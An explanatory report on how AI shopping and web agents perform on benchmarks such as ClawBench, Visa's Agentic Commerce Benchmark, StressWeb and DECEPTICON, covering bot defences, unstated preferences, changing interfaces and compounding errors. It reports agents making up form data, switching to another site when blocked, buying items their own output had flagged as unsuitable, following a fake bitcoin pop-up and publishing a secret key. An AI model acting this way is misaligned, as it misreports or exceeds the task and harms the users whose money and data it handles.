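The researchers read 26 of Sonnet's failed runs and gave some of them more than one label. Bot defences stopped eight runs. Seven ended just before the final submission, and five got stuck at a login or sign-up page. In four, the agent chose the wrong version of a product. Three got caught in a loop on a page that kept changing, and in two the agent made up information for a form.

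Zhang and colleagues describe the stops near the end as hesitation. Six of the eight models had many failures at the final confirmation step. But their main example looks more like a crashed run than hesitation. Sonnet had put a cleanser and a serum in its basket at the skincare shop Soko Glam. It was filling in the delivery address when the record broke off in the middle of the street name, 173 seconds into a 30-minute allowance.

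Some agents may also have stopped for a good reason, such as OpenAI's rule that they ask before paying. ClawBench gives the agent its instructions at the start and has no customer to give approval later, so an agent that waits for approval fails the task, even though the same pause could be correct in a real product.

In another failed task, Sonnet had to order a Big Mac and one 20-piece box of McNuggets on DoorDash. It put both in the basket and declared the order correct, but never completed a valid checkout. The judge also objected to the 20-piece box, because the person who did the task first had ordered two boxes of ten. The agent seems to have chosen the food it was asked for, so at least one of the four "wrong product" labels is doubtful.

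Agents sometimes changed the task when a website blocked them. GLM-5 was asked to apply for a rental flat on Zillow, but the site required proof that it was human. After several attempts to pass the check, the agent went to another rental site, typed in a search and stopped. In a sample of 40 very hard tasks, the researchers repeatedly found agents switching sites in this way, sites blocking agents, and sites requiring a code or billing details at the last step.

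### Newer ClawBench runs

The original results come from a single harness, and newer models have since replaced those in the table. Later runs of the same 153 tasks show that the harness matters a lot. In a harness called Hermes, Sonnet 4.6 rose from 33.3% to 56.9%, Haiku 4.5 from 18.3% to 30.1%, and GPT-5.4 from 6.5% to 25.5%, according to Zhang and colleagues' project page. Claude Opus 4.6, which was not in the first study, reached 61.4%. Some of the three models' gains may come from changes to the websites between the runs.

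The first eight models solved 85 different tasks between them, leaving 68 unsolved. Opus 4.6 alone solved 94 in Hermes, so at least nine of those 68 tasks are possible for an agent. The best ClawBench score is also no longer 33.3%, though Steel.dev's list still had that score in first place in November.

Zhang and colleagues describe a second version of the test, with 130 newer tasks on 63 platforms. Software first checks whether the agent sent the right kind of final request, and a judge model then checks whether the contents match the instructions. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led, passing the first check on 71 tasks (54.6%). The judge accepted 58 of those runs (44.6% of all tasks) when it rejected only clear contradictions, but just 32 (24.6%) when it also rejected anything ambiguous. GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% and 18.5% on the same two standards.

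Opus 4.7 reached the end of a task about half the time, and about one in five of its final requests clearly contradicted the instructions. The verdict on another 26 depended on how much doubt the judge would tolerate. Some doubt about a missing detail in a Pad Thai order is acceptable unless the customer has a peanut allergy.

### Task, model, harness or date

Following one model through several tests separates these influences most clearly. The results below are all from the first half of 2026 or concern models released by then.

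| Model | OSWorld-Verified | Online-Mind2Web | Odysseys | ClawBench in OpenClaw | ClawBench in Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 90.5% | 44.5% | – | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | – | 31.0% | 33.3% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 93.0% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 25.5% |

The task makes a large difference. Opus 4.6 scored 46 points lower on Odysseys than on Online-Mind2Web, and GPT-5.4 about 60 points lower. The harnesses also differed between the two benchmarks, but on ClawBench the largest gap between harnesses for a single model is 24 points.

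It is less clear that tasks are hard because they involve placing an order. Both Claude models did better on ClawBench in Hermes than on Odysseys, where they mostly had to look things up. A long list of requirements seems to have been at least as difficult for them as a checkout. GPT-5.4 did better on Odysseys, perhaps because it gave up so readily on ClawBench.

The harness can also matter on a test computer. In Yutori's table, Sonnet 4.6 scores 72.1% on its own and 81.5% inside an agent from the company Pointer that could also run code. A low step limit can make a customer's agent worse, even if the model inside is the same. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of OSWorld-Verified tasks with a limit of 15 steps and 62.9% with a limit of 100.

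OSWorld-Verified best shows progress between models, because the same team ran them all with the same limit of 100 steps. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4% in July 2025, Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% in October, Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% the following March, and Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August. Progress is harder to measure on live websites because shops redesign their pages and add new blocks between runs, so a change in score may not come from the model.

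The same agent runs can get different scores under different marking rules. Jang and colleagues marked the Odysseys runs a second time with the judge from Online-Mind2Web, which gives one verdict on the whole run. Opus 4.6's score fell from 44.5% to 37.0%, and GPT-5.4's from 33.5% to 21.5%. The original, more detailed checklist agreed better with human markers, so the higher scores are probably more accurate.

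Zhang and colleagues' results from mid-2026 include no model newer than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Given the progress on OSWorld-Verified, Fable 5 would very likely beat 61.4% on the original ClawBench tasks in the same harness. It may gain much less on sites such as Zillow, where the agent understood the task but could not access the site.

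## Open-ended goals: buying the right thing for someone who has not said everything

If someone types "buy me a good TV" and leaves for work, even an agent that never misclicks, misreads a page or gets stuck at a login can buy the wrong television. It can compare every set on sale and place a valid order, but the request is an underspecified goal, meaning that it leaves out information needed to tell a right result from a wrong one.

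An agent may lack information because the person knows something but hasn't said it, for example that the alcove is 50 inches wide or that a child will plug in a games console. The agent can find this out by asking one question. But the person may also have no preference yet. Someone who has never compared two kinds of screen can't say how much extra the better picture is worth, and if the agent asks, the person may make up an answer on the spot.

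Wishes can also conflict. A household may want a huge screen, a low price and a television that doesn't dominate the room, and someone has to decide which to give up. Wishes can change, too, once the person sees the options. A shopper with a firm limit of $600 may happily pay $650 for a television after seeing it next to a cheaper one.

People who shop for themselves work out most of what they want by browsing, so when an agent browses for them, they miss the chance to do this.

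### How guesses multiply

Suppose a buyer has ten requirements and states none of them, and the agent guesses each one right 90% of the time. If the guesses are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. To get all ten right in 90% of purchases, the agent would have to guess each requirement right about 99% of the time.

The 35% figure assumes that the agent's guesses are independent and that the buyer will reject a television that misses any requirement. Real requirements overlap, so an agent that correctly guesses the television is for gaming will probably get both the refresh rate and the sockets right. People also tolerate some misses. If the buyer would accept a set with up to two of the ten requirements wrong, the chance of an acceptable purchase rises from 35% to 93%. Agents are most likely to fail when a buyer has many strict requirements and states none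 of them.

Agents do much better with requirements that people state. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), the newest models almost never failed when told to stay within a budget or pick a given colour or brand. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) found that 16 models bought an item priced 20% above the shopper's stated limit in 0.4% of cases. Below the limit, price hardly mattered. Under looser instructions, the models bought at least 91% of the time, whether the item cost 12% or 90% of what the shopper was willing to pay.

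### Visa's shopping test

The payments company Visa (2026) tested how well models find out what a customer has left unsaid. In its Agentic Commerce Benchmark, released in November, the customer was another AI agent, which had a list of needs but volunteered only some of them. Each of 22 models from 12 AI labs went through 15 shopping scenarios three times, for a total of 990 runs. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) lists the three products covered as a television, a laptop and a hair appliance.

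In one scenario, the customer wants a new television, mentions a brand that a relative recommended, and has a membership with an outside supplier. The model has to get the rest from the customer, including the budget, what the family's games need, and support for HDR10+, a picture format used in the family's videos. Roberts also mentions a 30-day return window and Dolby Vision, a competing picture format. Many sets support only one of the two formats, so the recommended brand could easily be the wrong one.

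A model passed only if it uncovered every requirement and then made the right decision, which could be to buy nothing. A model that picked a suitable television by luck still failed.

| Result | Share of runs passed |
|---|---|
| All 22 models | 57.2% |
| The two best models | 82.2% each (37 of 45) |
| The worst model | 28.9% (13 of 45) |
| The five models that uncovered the most needs | 70.2% |
| The five that uncovered the fewest | 44.4% |
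| The five most expensive models | 67.1% |
| The five cheapest | 50.2% |

Visa's announcement doesn't name the models. Roberts puts versions of Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse in joint first place, a Claude agent third with 76%, and an OpenAI agent sixth with 64%. The article garbles the names of the top two, and its "Aragon 4" is probably Gemini 4 Argon.

The ranking of the top models means little, because only three runs out of 45 separate first place from third and the margin of error on the best score extends from about 69% to 91%. The margin is wider still because a model's three attempts at one scenario tended to go the same way. Models passed all three attempts 34.2% of the time, compared with the 19% expected if each attempt had an independent 57.2% chance of passing. Even so, Visa says models often failed when they repeated a scenario they had already passed. A week later, *Visa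 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」* (蘇, 2026) reported slightly lower figures from Visa's Taiwan office, with 56.6% overall, a difference of about six runs, and 33% for three passes in a row.

About 54% of the failed runs, or roughly 23% of all runs, ended in a purchase. Some of those customers may have got a television that suited them, because a run also counted as failed if the model bought the right set without uncovering every need. So at most about 23% of all runs ended in a wrong purchase. This rule also partly explains why the models that uncovered the most needs scored best, since uncovering every need was half of the test.

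The simulated customer makes the task simpler than it is with a person because it starts with a fixed list of needs. The test therefore mainly covers needs that the customer has but hasn't stated, and is much less informative about people who have no preference yet or who change their minds halfway. It also uses only three products, which is a narrow base for a claim about shopping in general. *RealWorldShop* (2026) comes closer to testing changes of mind, with conversations in which the customer's constraints change as the agent presents products.

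Visa has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells payment services for agents. In *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?* (Forestell, 2026), Visa's product chief reported that 23% of US consumers trust generative AI to handle payments, and that 61% do when Visa secures the transaction. Forestell also wrote that AI could already find products "quite well", two months before Visa reported that models failed 43% of its product-finding runs. Visa's commercial interest is a weak reason to doubt that failure rate, because a company that wants people to use shopping agents has little reason to exaggerate how often they fail.

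Because the benchmark doesn't yet include checkout or payment, it helps isolate this one cause, and the models still failed often. But clear instructions aren't enough either. The tasks in Odysseys spelled out what the user wanted in detail, and the best agent fully completed fewer than half of them. Failures in choosing a product and in checking out also compound. If an agent chose the right product 82% of the time, and then got through checkout as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on ClawBench's shopping tasks (10 of 16), it would get the right product to the customer about half the time.

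### When a question is worth asking

An agent could avoid most wrong guesses by asking about everything, but then the person might as well do the shopping. A question is worth asking if

wL > b

where w is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, L is the cost of a wrong guess, and b is the burden of answering. Suppose answering takes half a minute that the person values at 50 cents. If the agent has a 10% chance of guessing the wrong screen size, and a wrong size costs $40 in time and return postage, guessing costs $4 on average. The agent should ask. It may be much less sure about the colour of the stand, with a 50% chance of being wrong. But if the person would barely mind, and a wrong colour costs them the equivalent of 50 cents, guessing costs only 25 cents and the agent should choose one itself.

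The agent should therefore ask about details where a wrong guess would cause serious problems, which may not be the details it is least sure about. It should ask only if the answer could change the purchase. If every set in the price range works with the child's console, the agent doesn't need to ask about the console.

The rule assumes the answer removes all doubt. If the answer only lowers the chance of a mistake from w to w′, the question is worth (w − w′)L. For someone with no settled preference, w′ may be almost as high as w. "Do you need Dolby Vision?" is a poor question for a person who has never heard of it. The agent would do better to show two TVs, explain the difference and give both prices, since people find it easier to react to options than to describe what they want in advance.

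An agent that judges questions one at a time can also ask too few. Suppose that missing any of the ten requirements from before means returning the television at a cost of $40. Settling one requirement raises the chance of a fully right purchase from 35% to 39%, which is worth about $1.55. If the person values the effort of each answer at $2, that question doesn't seem worth asking. But settling all ten is worth $26 and takes $20 of effort. The last question is worth $4, because the other nine requirements are already settled. In practice people also lose patience, so the tenth question probably bothers them more than the first.

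Sometimes the customer can't supply the missing fact. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes an agent that has to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The resort's page gives a nightly rate that includes a mandatory charge, but it doesn't list the tax, so the agent can read the whole page and still not know whether the stay fits the budget. The agent can usefully ask only whether the customer will accept the risk of going over budget or wants it to look elsewhere.

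### Models buy where people would check

Shimizu and colleagues compared models with people on when an agent may buy without checking first. Each of their 270 cases was a short card about a shopper and an item of clothing or a hotel. It gave the shopper's history, a known worry such as fit, what the product information showed about that worry, the price, the return policy and the stock. Fifteen people played the shopper and chose the most they would let an agent do: not buy, ask first, or buy automatically. The researchers started with an entirely favourable case, then changed one detail at a time to see its effect.

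Even when everything was favourable, most of the 63 judgments were against an automatic purchase. In 33, people wanted the agent to ask first, and in four they wanted it not to buy. Across all cases, people wanted the agent to ask roughly half the time, but the models asked 4% of the time.

Part of this gap comes from the models' instructions. The researchers told the models that the shopper had delegated the purchase and didn't want unnecessary messages. When told instead to buy only if certain and otherwise ask, the models became more cautious than the people. Developers can therefore change how often an agent asks, but the agent can't learn from a general instruction which purchases a particular person would want to check.

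Some of the models' choices are hard to defend under any instruction. They bought 89% of the items that the card described as a poor match for the shopper's taste. They also bought items when the product information on the shopper's worry was missing or contradictory, and in 60% of those purchases their own output had mentioned the problem. Agents in OSWorld 2.0 similarly guessed when they should have asked.

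The human comparison is rough, because the 15 people were acting out someone else's preferences and often disagreed. Their agreement was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the 15 also co-wrote the paper, but the main results held without them. The models answered a single prompt, so they could not learn more through conversation.

An agent that always stops before payment, as OpenAI requires, would prevent these automatic purchases, but the user could still approve the wrong item. Someone who forgot to mention the console in the request may well forget it again when asked to approve a $589 television.

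### What agents choose when left to guess

An agent that doesn't ask what the user prefers still has to choose a product, and Allouah and colleagues studied those choices in a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. The agent had to find "a good" stapler, washing machine or other product for a typical person with no particular requirements. For each of eight product types, they created 500 arrangements, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, number of reviews and labels. This let them separate the effect of a product's position or label from that of its quality.

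A product's position on the page had a large effect on whether the models chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row raised its chances roughly as much as halving its price. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column, Claude the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side.

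Labels and ratings mattered too. The table shows what happened to a product that a model would otherwise have chosen 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Added a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Raised the rating by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Preferring better ratings and distrusting advertising is sensible, and a shop's recommendation may contain some information. Preferring the top row is harder to justify, especially if the shop decides what goes there. The models also sometimes missed a plainly better product. When one product was rated 0.1 higher than otherwise identical alternatives, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials.

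Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped. The bias remained when they received the products as plain data, without a page or pictures, so it doesn't come from how they read the screen. Sellers could exploit such tendencies. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but a quarter produced a significant gain, and one mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points.

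These models date from mid-2025, and their biases have probably changed since. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash during the research switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. The experiment had no human shoppers for comparison, and people also favour top results and recommended products. But a person who lazily picks the first television is at least spending their own money, while someone who delegates the choice may not know that position affected it.

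Shimizu and colleagues' newer tests suggest that sales pressure can still work on agents. With the most permissive instruction, a low-stock notice made the models 12 percentage points more likely to buy an item whose product information didn't settle the shopper's worry. For one model the increase was 40 points. Allouah and colleagues had found that scarcity labels had no effect or made agents slightly less likely to choose a product, but their agents were choosing among eight products, while Shimizu's were deciding whether to buy a single one.

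### Memory, better questions, returns and repeat orders

Past orders can supply facts such as a shoe size or the model of a games console, so a common argument is that agents will stop needing to ask questions as they learn about their users. *EComAgentBench* (2026) tests whether agents can piece together requirements from the request, the user's profile and their own questions. Past orders help less with a television, which most people buy only every several years, often for a different room or family. They can also mislead an agent because they include gifts and mistakes.

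Shimizu and colleagues found that an agent could learn, within limits, when a person wants to be asked before a purchase. A simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of someone's judgments typically predicted 79% of that person's other decisions about automatic buying, better than any of the 80 combinations of model and instruction the researchers tried. But the predictions didn't carry over between kinds of purchase. For the one person who judged all 270 cases, a model trained on clothes or hotels scored 0.83 to 0.91 on the same kind of purchase and only about 0.3 on the other. Forty decisions about shoes may therefore do little to help an agent predict how someone wants it to buy a television.

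Better questioning looks more promising, since the gap between Visa's best and worst models shows that some are already much better at it. Keeping track of the answers would also help. RealWorldShop tells its agents to record which products the customer rejected and why, which limits are negotiable, and which earlier candidates no longer fit because the customer's wishes have changed. A separate check can catch some of the purchases that an agent should have asked about. Shimizu and colleagues had a second, cheaper model read the product information before each purchase and ask the shopper to confirm if that information didn't settle their worry. The check stopped every purchase with inadequate information, with only about a quarter of the confirmations that asking every time would require. However, the researchers had planted the gaps in the product information themselves, and real shop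 pages are messier.

Easy returns work differently, by making a wrong guess cheaper. In the earlier break-even example, cutting the cost of a wrong television from $40 to $10 would lower the success rate the agent needs from 84% to 60%. Returns only help if the buyer notices the problem in time, and the buyer may not discover a missing picture format until someone plays the family videos at Christmas. Agents also don't yet reliably choose returnable goods. With the most permissive instruction, the models in Shimizu and colleagues' study held back from only 17% of non-returnable clothing purchases and 10% of non-refundable hotel bookings.

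The safest course is to give agents only repeat orders. "The same coffee as last time" names the product, so there is almost nothing to guess. A survey by Visa lists reordering among the repetitive tasks that people want agents to take over, and reordering also seems to match how much control people are willing to give up. In a survey of 25,590 people that Shimizu and colleagues cite, 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone. Even a repeat order becomes open-ended if the coffee is out of stock or has doubled in price, and the agent should then ask the user. The bigger drawback is that an agent limited to repeat orders saves people very little, because many shops already offer a subscription that sends the same coffee every month.

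## Variable interfaces: the same task on pages that differ and change

An agent that knows exactly which television to buy still has to operate the shop's pages, which differ from each other in several ways.

| What varies | Example when buying a television |
|---|---|
| The site | One shop filters by screen size with tick boxes, another with a slider |
| The version of the site | After a redesign, the basket opens in a side panel |
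| The visit | A cookie banner covers the page, or a returning customer sees a personalised layout |
| The control | The agent picks the delivery date in a pop-up calendar, or types it |
| Faults | The page loads without working buttons, or the server returns an error |

A fixed script breaks under such changes because it typically finds a button by its address in the page's code, such as "the second button in the third box". If the shop inserts a banner, that address may lead to something else. Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) note in *SkillShift-Bench* that recorded scripts mostly break because addresses change or pages are reorganised, rather than because the site has lost a function. An agent that reads the screen should do better, because it can look for whatever says "Add to basket".

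After finding the button, the agent still has to work out how it operates, click it accurately and notice if nothing happened. Some agents save a procedure that worked and reuse it later, which gives them the same weakness as a script. Chen and colleagues tested saved procedures on 355 tasks in GitLab, Magento and WordPress, changing the sites but keeping every task possible. With the changes, agents succeeded less often and needed more steps, and pop-ups that blocked the page hurt performance most.

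### One site in six designs

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests the effect of redesigns alone, using an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs based on different eras of the web. Some old designs have the search box at the bottom of the page, and a modern version of the shop shows pop-up advertisements. The content and tasks stay the same, so any consistent difference in scores comes from the design. People solved 97.1% of the tasks in every design.

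The agents ran on small open models and did far worse. Depending on which of the six designs it faced, Qwen-3 VL 8B had a success rate of 20% to 28% when it read the page code and 3% to 21% when it used screenshots with numbered labels on the elements. Ishmam and Marino suggest that results varied more with screenshots because a redesign changes a page's appearance more than its code.

Training on a single design made a model more brittle. The table shows success rates for Qwen-3 4B, a text-only model.

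| Designs used in training | Oldest design | Fifth design | Sixth design |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Oldest only | 23.0% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| First five | 31.7% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on the oldest design alone raised the model's success rate on that design by one point and roughly halved it on the two newest. Training on five designs also helped with the sixth, which the model had never seen. Recording example clicks by hand in every design would be slow, so people refined one plan per task and a teacher model carried it out in each design. The big commercial models were presumably trained on far more varied pages, so these results are weak evidence of how brittle those models are.

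*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment that included larger models. The researchers built six simple apps and varied their colours, fonts, language and text. The 15 tasks were easy, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list. Even so, Claude 4 Sonnet's success at sending a message ranged from 75% in one version to 20% in another, and GPT-4o's from 42% to zero. Some of that spread is chance, because the 10,000-plus runs were divided among seven agents, 15 tasks and eight variations, or only about a dozen runs per combination.

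No single change hurt every agent. A dark theme lowered the scores of UI-TARS, which works only from screenshots, but the other agents didn't follow the same pattern. Some models did better with German text and others did worse. A developer who tests an agent on only one version of an app could therefore easily miss the agent's weaknesses.

### One date, several ways to enter it

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a train for 4 October 2026. The agent might only have to click the 4 in a pop-up calendar that already shows October, or it might have to type the date in the format the site expects. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) tests such differences on six mock Russian sites for shopping, travel and documents. It has 65 tasks written by hand and 87 copies of them, nearly all of which change just one control or the colour theme. The site records each event, such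 as the date it received, and the agent passes only if every required event has the right values.

This design could measure how much a calendar matters, but the published scores combine the original tasks with the copies, so they don't separate the effect of any one control.

The way an agent reads the page still matters for recent models. Qwen3.8-27B passed 74% to 76% of tasks in harnesses that gave it a list of the page's elements, but 48% in one that gave it only screenshots. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best result, passing 82.2% in a harness called OpenManus, but it passed 57.2% in another called OpenHands.

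The top agent passed all four tasks that were mainly about choosing a date. That is encouraging after the very low scores on date ranges in the CAP test, but four tasks on mock sites are weak evidence. The agent did worse on more routine shopping tasks, passing 48 of 66 that centred on the basket and 26 of 33 that centred on a counter, such as one for the number of guests.

### Pop-ups, dead clicks and error pages

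In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied disturbances that can appear on any visit. They built ten websites with 149 tasks and ran each task on a clean version of the site and six disturbed versions. The agents received both screenshots and page code. The table gives partial scores, with the average taken over eight models.

| Version of the site | Average | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
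|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 54% | 55.5% | 55.0% |
| Decoys and clutter in the page code | 50% | 49.6% | 51.5% |
| Tilted, resized or shifted elements | 46% | 49.1% | 41.6% |
| Actions fail at random, 35% of the time | 46% | 45.5% | 47.7% |
| Pop-ups | 43% | 39.8% | 42.3% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31% | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Some buttons need a double click, without notice | 26% | 23.4% | 28.9% |

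Computer science graduate students reached every checkpoint in every version. They took about seven steps on the clean sites and ten with pop-ups, while the agents averaged about 62 on the clean sites.

The double-click versions caused the largest drops, but few real websites work that way. Pop-ups are more relevant to shopping, and they lowered the agents' scores by 11 points on average. The agents also missed nearly half the checkpoints on the clean sites, where the students missed none, so disturbances explain only part of the gap between agents and people in this test.

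Sometimes a page fails to load. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) placed a program between the browser and the website to delay pages or replace them with error messages. This let them add faults to three existing tests without changing the tests or the agents. To simulate a network error, they delayed the page for ten seconds and then showed an error page. They mainly used GPT-4o.

| Test | No fault | Network error | Network error, agent told to refresh |
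|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| REAL (copies of popular sites) | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| WebVoyager (live sites) | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% |

On WebArena, the agent's average run fell from 12.6 steps to 3.2 because it quickly declared the task impossible. A person would probably have refreshed the page, so Kara and colleagues added an instruction to do that after a temporary error. The instruction recovered almost all of the loss on WebVoyager, about 40% on WebArena, and none on REAL. The results may have varied because each test used a different harness.

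Slow-loading JavaScript, the code that makes many buttons work, hardly affected scores on WebVoyager but lowered them on the other two tests. WebVoyager uses live sites, which load many more JavaScript files, so delaying a few of them had less effect. These figures come from GPT-4o, an old model, so they are a poor guide to how often a current agent would give up. Refreshing the page at checkout risks a duplicate order.

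### Real sites and missed clicks

Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) collected 109 tasks from 98 people for *BROWSERARENA*, such as finding the day's last train from Cardiff to Barry Docks. Two of five models, all from early 2025, attempted each task. The person who submitted the task then chose the better attempt and marked the steps that went wrong.

The researchers identified three recurring problems in these notes: CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners, and going straight to a web address when a search might have been quicker. To study the banners, they ran 80 more tasks on the BBC's website, which reliably showed a privacy notice. The four models that could process screenshots detected the banner in 54% to 100% of tasks, but closed only 5% to 18% of the banners they detected. Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected every banner but closed only 7.5% of them, so better detection would not have helped it much.

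Banners were a smaller problem in the tasks that people chose themselves. In one grouping of 218 pieces of feedback, 12 concerned failures with cookie consent and 54 concerned repeated parsing errors, which occur when software can't read text in the form it expects. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first in people's votes, although it was the only model that couldn't see screenshots. That ranking is uncertain because it rests on 109 comparisons among five models, but it doesn't suggest that vision was decisive.

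*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) traced many failures to the harness. Han entered an agent in a contest to look up facts on live websites, using Claude Opus 4.6 for all four submissions. In early runs, every click landed at three-quarters of the intended distance from the left and top edges of the page. The harness had sent a 1920-by-1080-pixel screenshot, which the model's service shrank to about 1440 by 810. The model gave positions on the smaller image, but the harness applied them to the full-size page.

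On a film-search page, for example, the model placed the "Movie" button at (284, 396). The harness needed to multiply both numbers by 4/3 and click at (379, 528). Han compared 24 tasks before and after a set of changes that included this correction, and the number solved rose from 8 to 20. Someone watching the earlier runs would have seen the agent click on empty space and could easily have concluded that the model misread the page.

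Other faults were just as hard to see from outside. The browser draws the open list of a standard dropdown menu separately from the page, so the list was missing from the screenshots. In one task, the model clicked the same menu nine times and gave up. According to the instructions, the harness would press Enter after certain text, but it never did, and 22% of typing actions depended on that keypress.

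The agent's official score rose from 31 to 57 out of 100 in five days. The model stayed the same and the gain is too large to be mostly luck, so most of it came from changes to the harness. Han estimates that about seven of the first ten points came from finishing more tasks before the time limit, rather than from better clicks. The contest only involved looking things up, so the results don't show how much the same repairs would help at a checkout.

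### Pages designed to mislead

A shop can preselect an extended warranty, or print "No thanks" in small grey letters beside a bright "Protect my purchase" button. Researchers call such designs dark patterns, meaning interfaces that steer people towards choices they would not otherwise make. A preselected warranty is difficult for an agent to handle because the order goes through with no sign of a problem, even though the customer has paid for something extra.

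*DECEPTICON* (2025) compared how agents performed on manipulative pages and on control pages. On the control pages, leading agents completed more than 99% of tasks and never reached the outcome that a dark pattern would push. On the manipulative pages, all the agents were highly susceptible to the dark patterns. The agents could operate the pages, so the misleading design caused the failures. More capable models were not necessarily more resistant.

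Kara and colleagues tried a cruder trick, a pop-up offering free bitcoin with a large green "accept" button. GPT-4o clicked the button in 109 of 112 tasks, and the most cautious of the three models clicked it in 97. In some runs, the agent then continued on the fake site that the button opened, and in one it searched there for a laptop. This test was harder than declining a warranty because the preferred response was to report that the task could not be done. Agents usually responded correctly to harmless pop-ups that had a close button.

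People fall for misleading pages too. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) cites research on resignation, in which people accept the default just to get past repeated consent requests. An agent doesn't tire in this way, and a harness could compare the basket with the original request before every payment. That check should catch an added warranty, but it would not reveal that a countdown clock had rushed the agent into choosing a worse television.

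### Have better vision models solved this?

Unfamiliar layouts are much less of an obstacle than they were. The best agents have almost solved Online-Mind2Web's look-up tasks on live sites. On the benchmark behind Han's contest, Anthropic's computer-use agent scored 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 47% with Claude Opus 4.8. Opus models are larger than Sonnet models, so not all of that gain comes from the newer generation.

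It is less clear whether stronger models cope better with disruptions on a page. In Bai and colleagues' test, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 90% of its undisrupted score when pop-ups appeared, while Claude Opus 4.5 kept 77% and GPT-5.2 kept 72%. The two larger models still scored slightly higher, but they had lost almost all of their lead. These models are about a year old, and today's may recover better. But the problem probably remains, since GPT-5.6 Sol also did much worse when researchers added hazards to its tasks.

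Improving a model's vision doesn't fix a harness that clicks in the wrong place or omits a menu from the screenshot. A stronger model may work around these faults, for instance by using the keyboard, but the developer can fix them for every model at once.

A person would rarely fail on the same pages, except where the design is meant to mislead. That makes variable interfaces a weakness of agents, but not necessarily the main reason live purchases fail. In the failed ClawBench runs that researchers read closely, bot defences stopped more attempts than changing pages did.

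## How errors add up over a long task

An agent may need dozens of steps to buy a television, and any of them can go wrong. A common argument blames this for agents' failures on long tasks. It assumes that every step has the same chance of an error, that errors are independent of each other, and that a single error spoils the task. If e is the chance of an error at each step and n is the number of steps, then:

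success rate = (1 − e)^n

If an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step, it completes 61% of 50-step tasks but only 5% of 300-step tasks. An ordinary purchase is probably closer to 50 steps than 300, since Claude Sonnet 4.6's successful ClawBench runs took a median of 64 tool calls.

The formula also has an encouraging side. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged it to give the longest task an agent can complete with a chosen chance of success, s:

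longest task = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

An agent that errs on 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. If it errs on 0.1% of steps, it has the same chance of completing a task of about 693 steps. A test of single steps would show accuracy rising only from 99% to 99.9%, even though the agent could handle tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues offer this as an illustration, because its assumptions don't hold for real agents.

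### Errors that cluster, do no harm or get repaired

Errors are not spread evenly across tasks. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps on average, but half its tasks are on familiar sites, where the rate is 0.1%, and half are on awkward sites, where it is 1.9%. The agent then completes 37% of its 300-step tasks, compared with 5% if the rate were 1% on every site. Nearly all the successes come from the familiar sites.

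Real agents show this pattern. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, ran GPT-5 repeatedly on programming tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Results from repeated runs on OSWorld clustered by task in a similar way.

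Many errors also do no harm. An agent that opens the wrong product page goes back and loses only a few seconds. If only one error in five affects the final order, the rate of harmful errors per step is 0.2% rather than 1%, and agents complete 55% of 300-step tasks instead of 5%.

Agents can repair harmful errors too. If they repair a share r of them, the formula becomes:

success rate = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

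The table keeps e at 1%.

| Share of errors repaired | 50 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 5% |
| 50% | 78% | 22% |
| 90% | 95% | 74% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 97% |

Repairing 90% of errors has the same effect as making a tenth as many. But a repair takes extra steps, which can also go wrong, and an agent can waste a lot of time on repairs that don't work. Some agents did this on ClawBench when they kept retrying blocked pages.

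Some errors cannot be undone. A shop may let a customer cancel an order for a short time, but a non-refundable hotel booking or an email sent to the wrong person is final. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, describes an agent that published a software project without noticing that one of its files contained a secret access key. Deleting the file afterwards would not make the key secret again.

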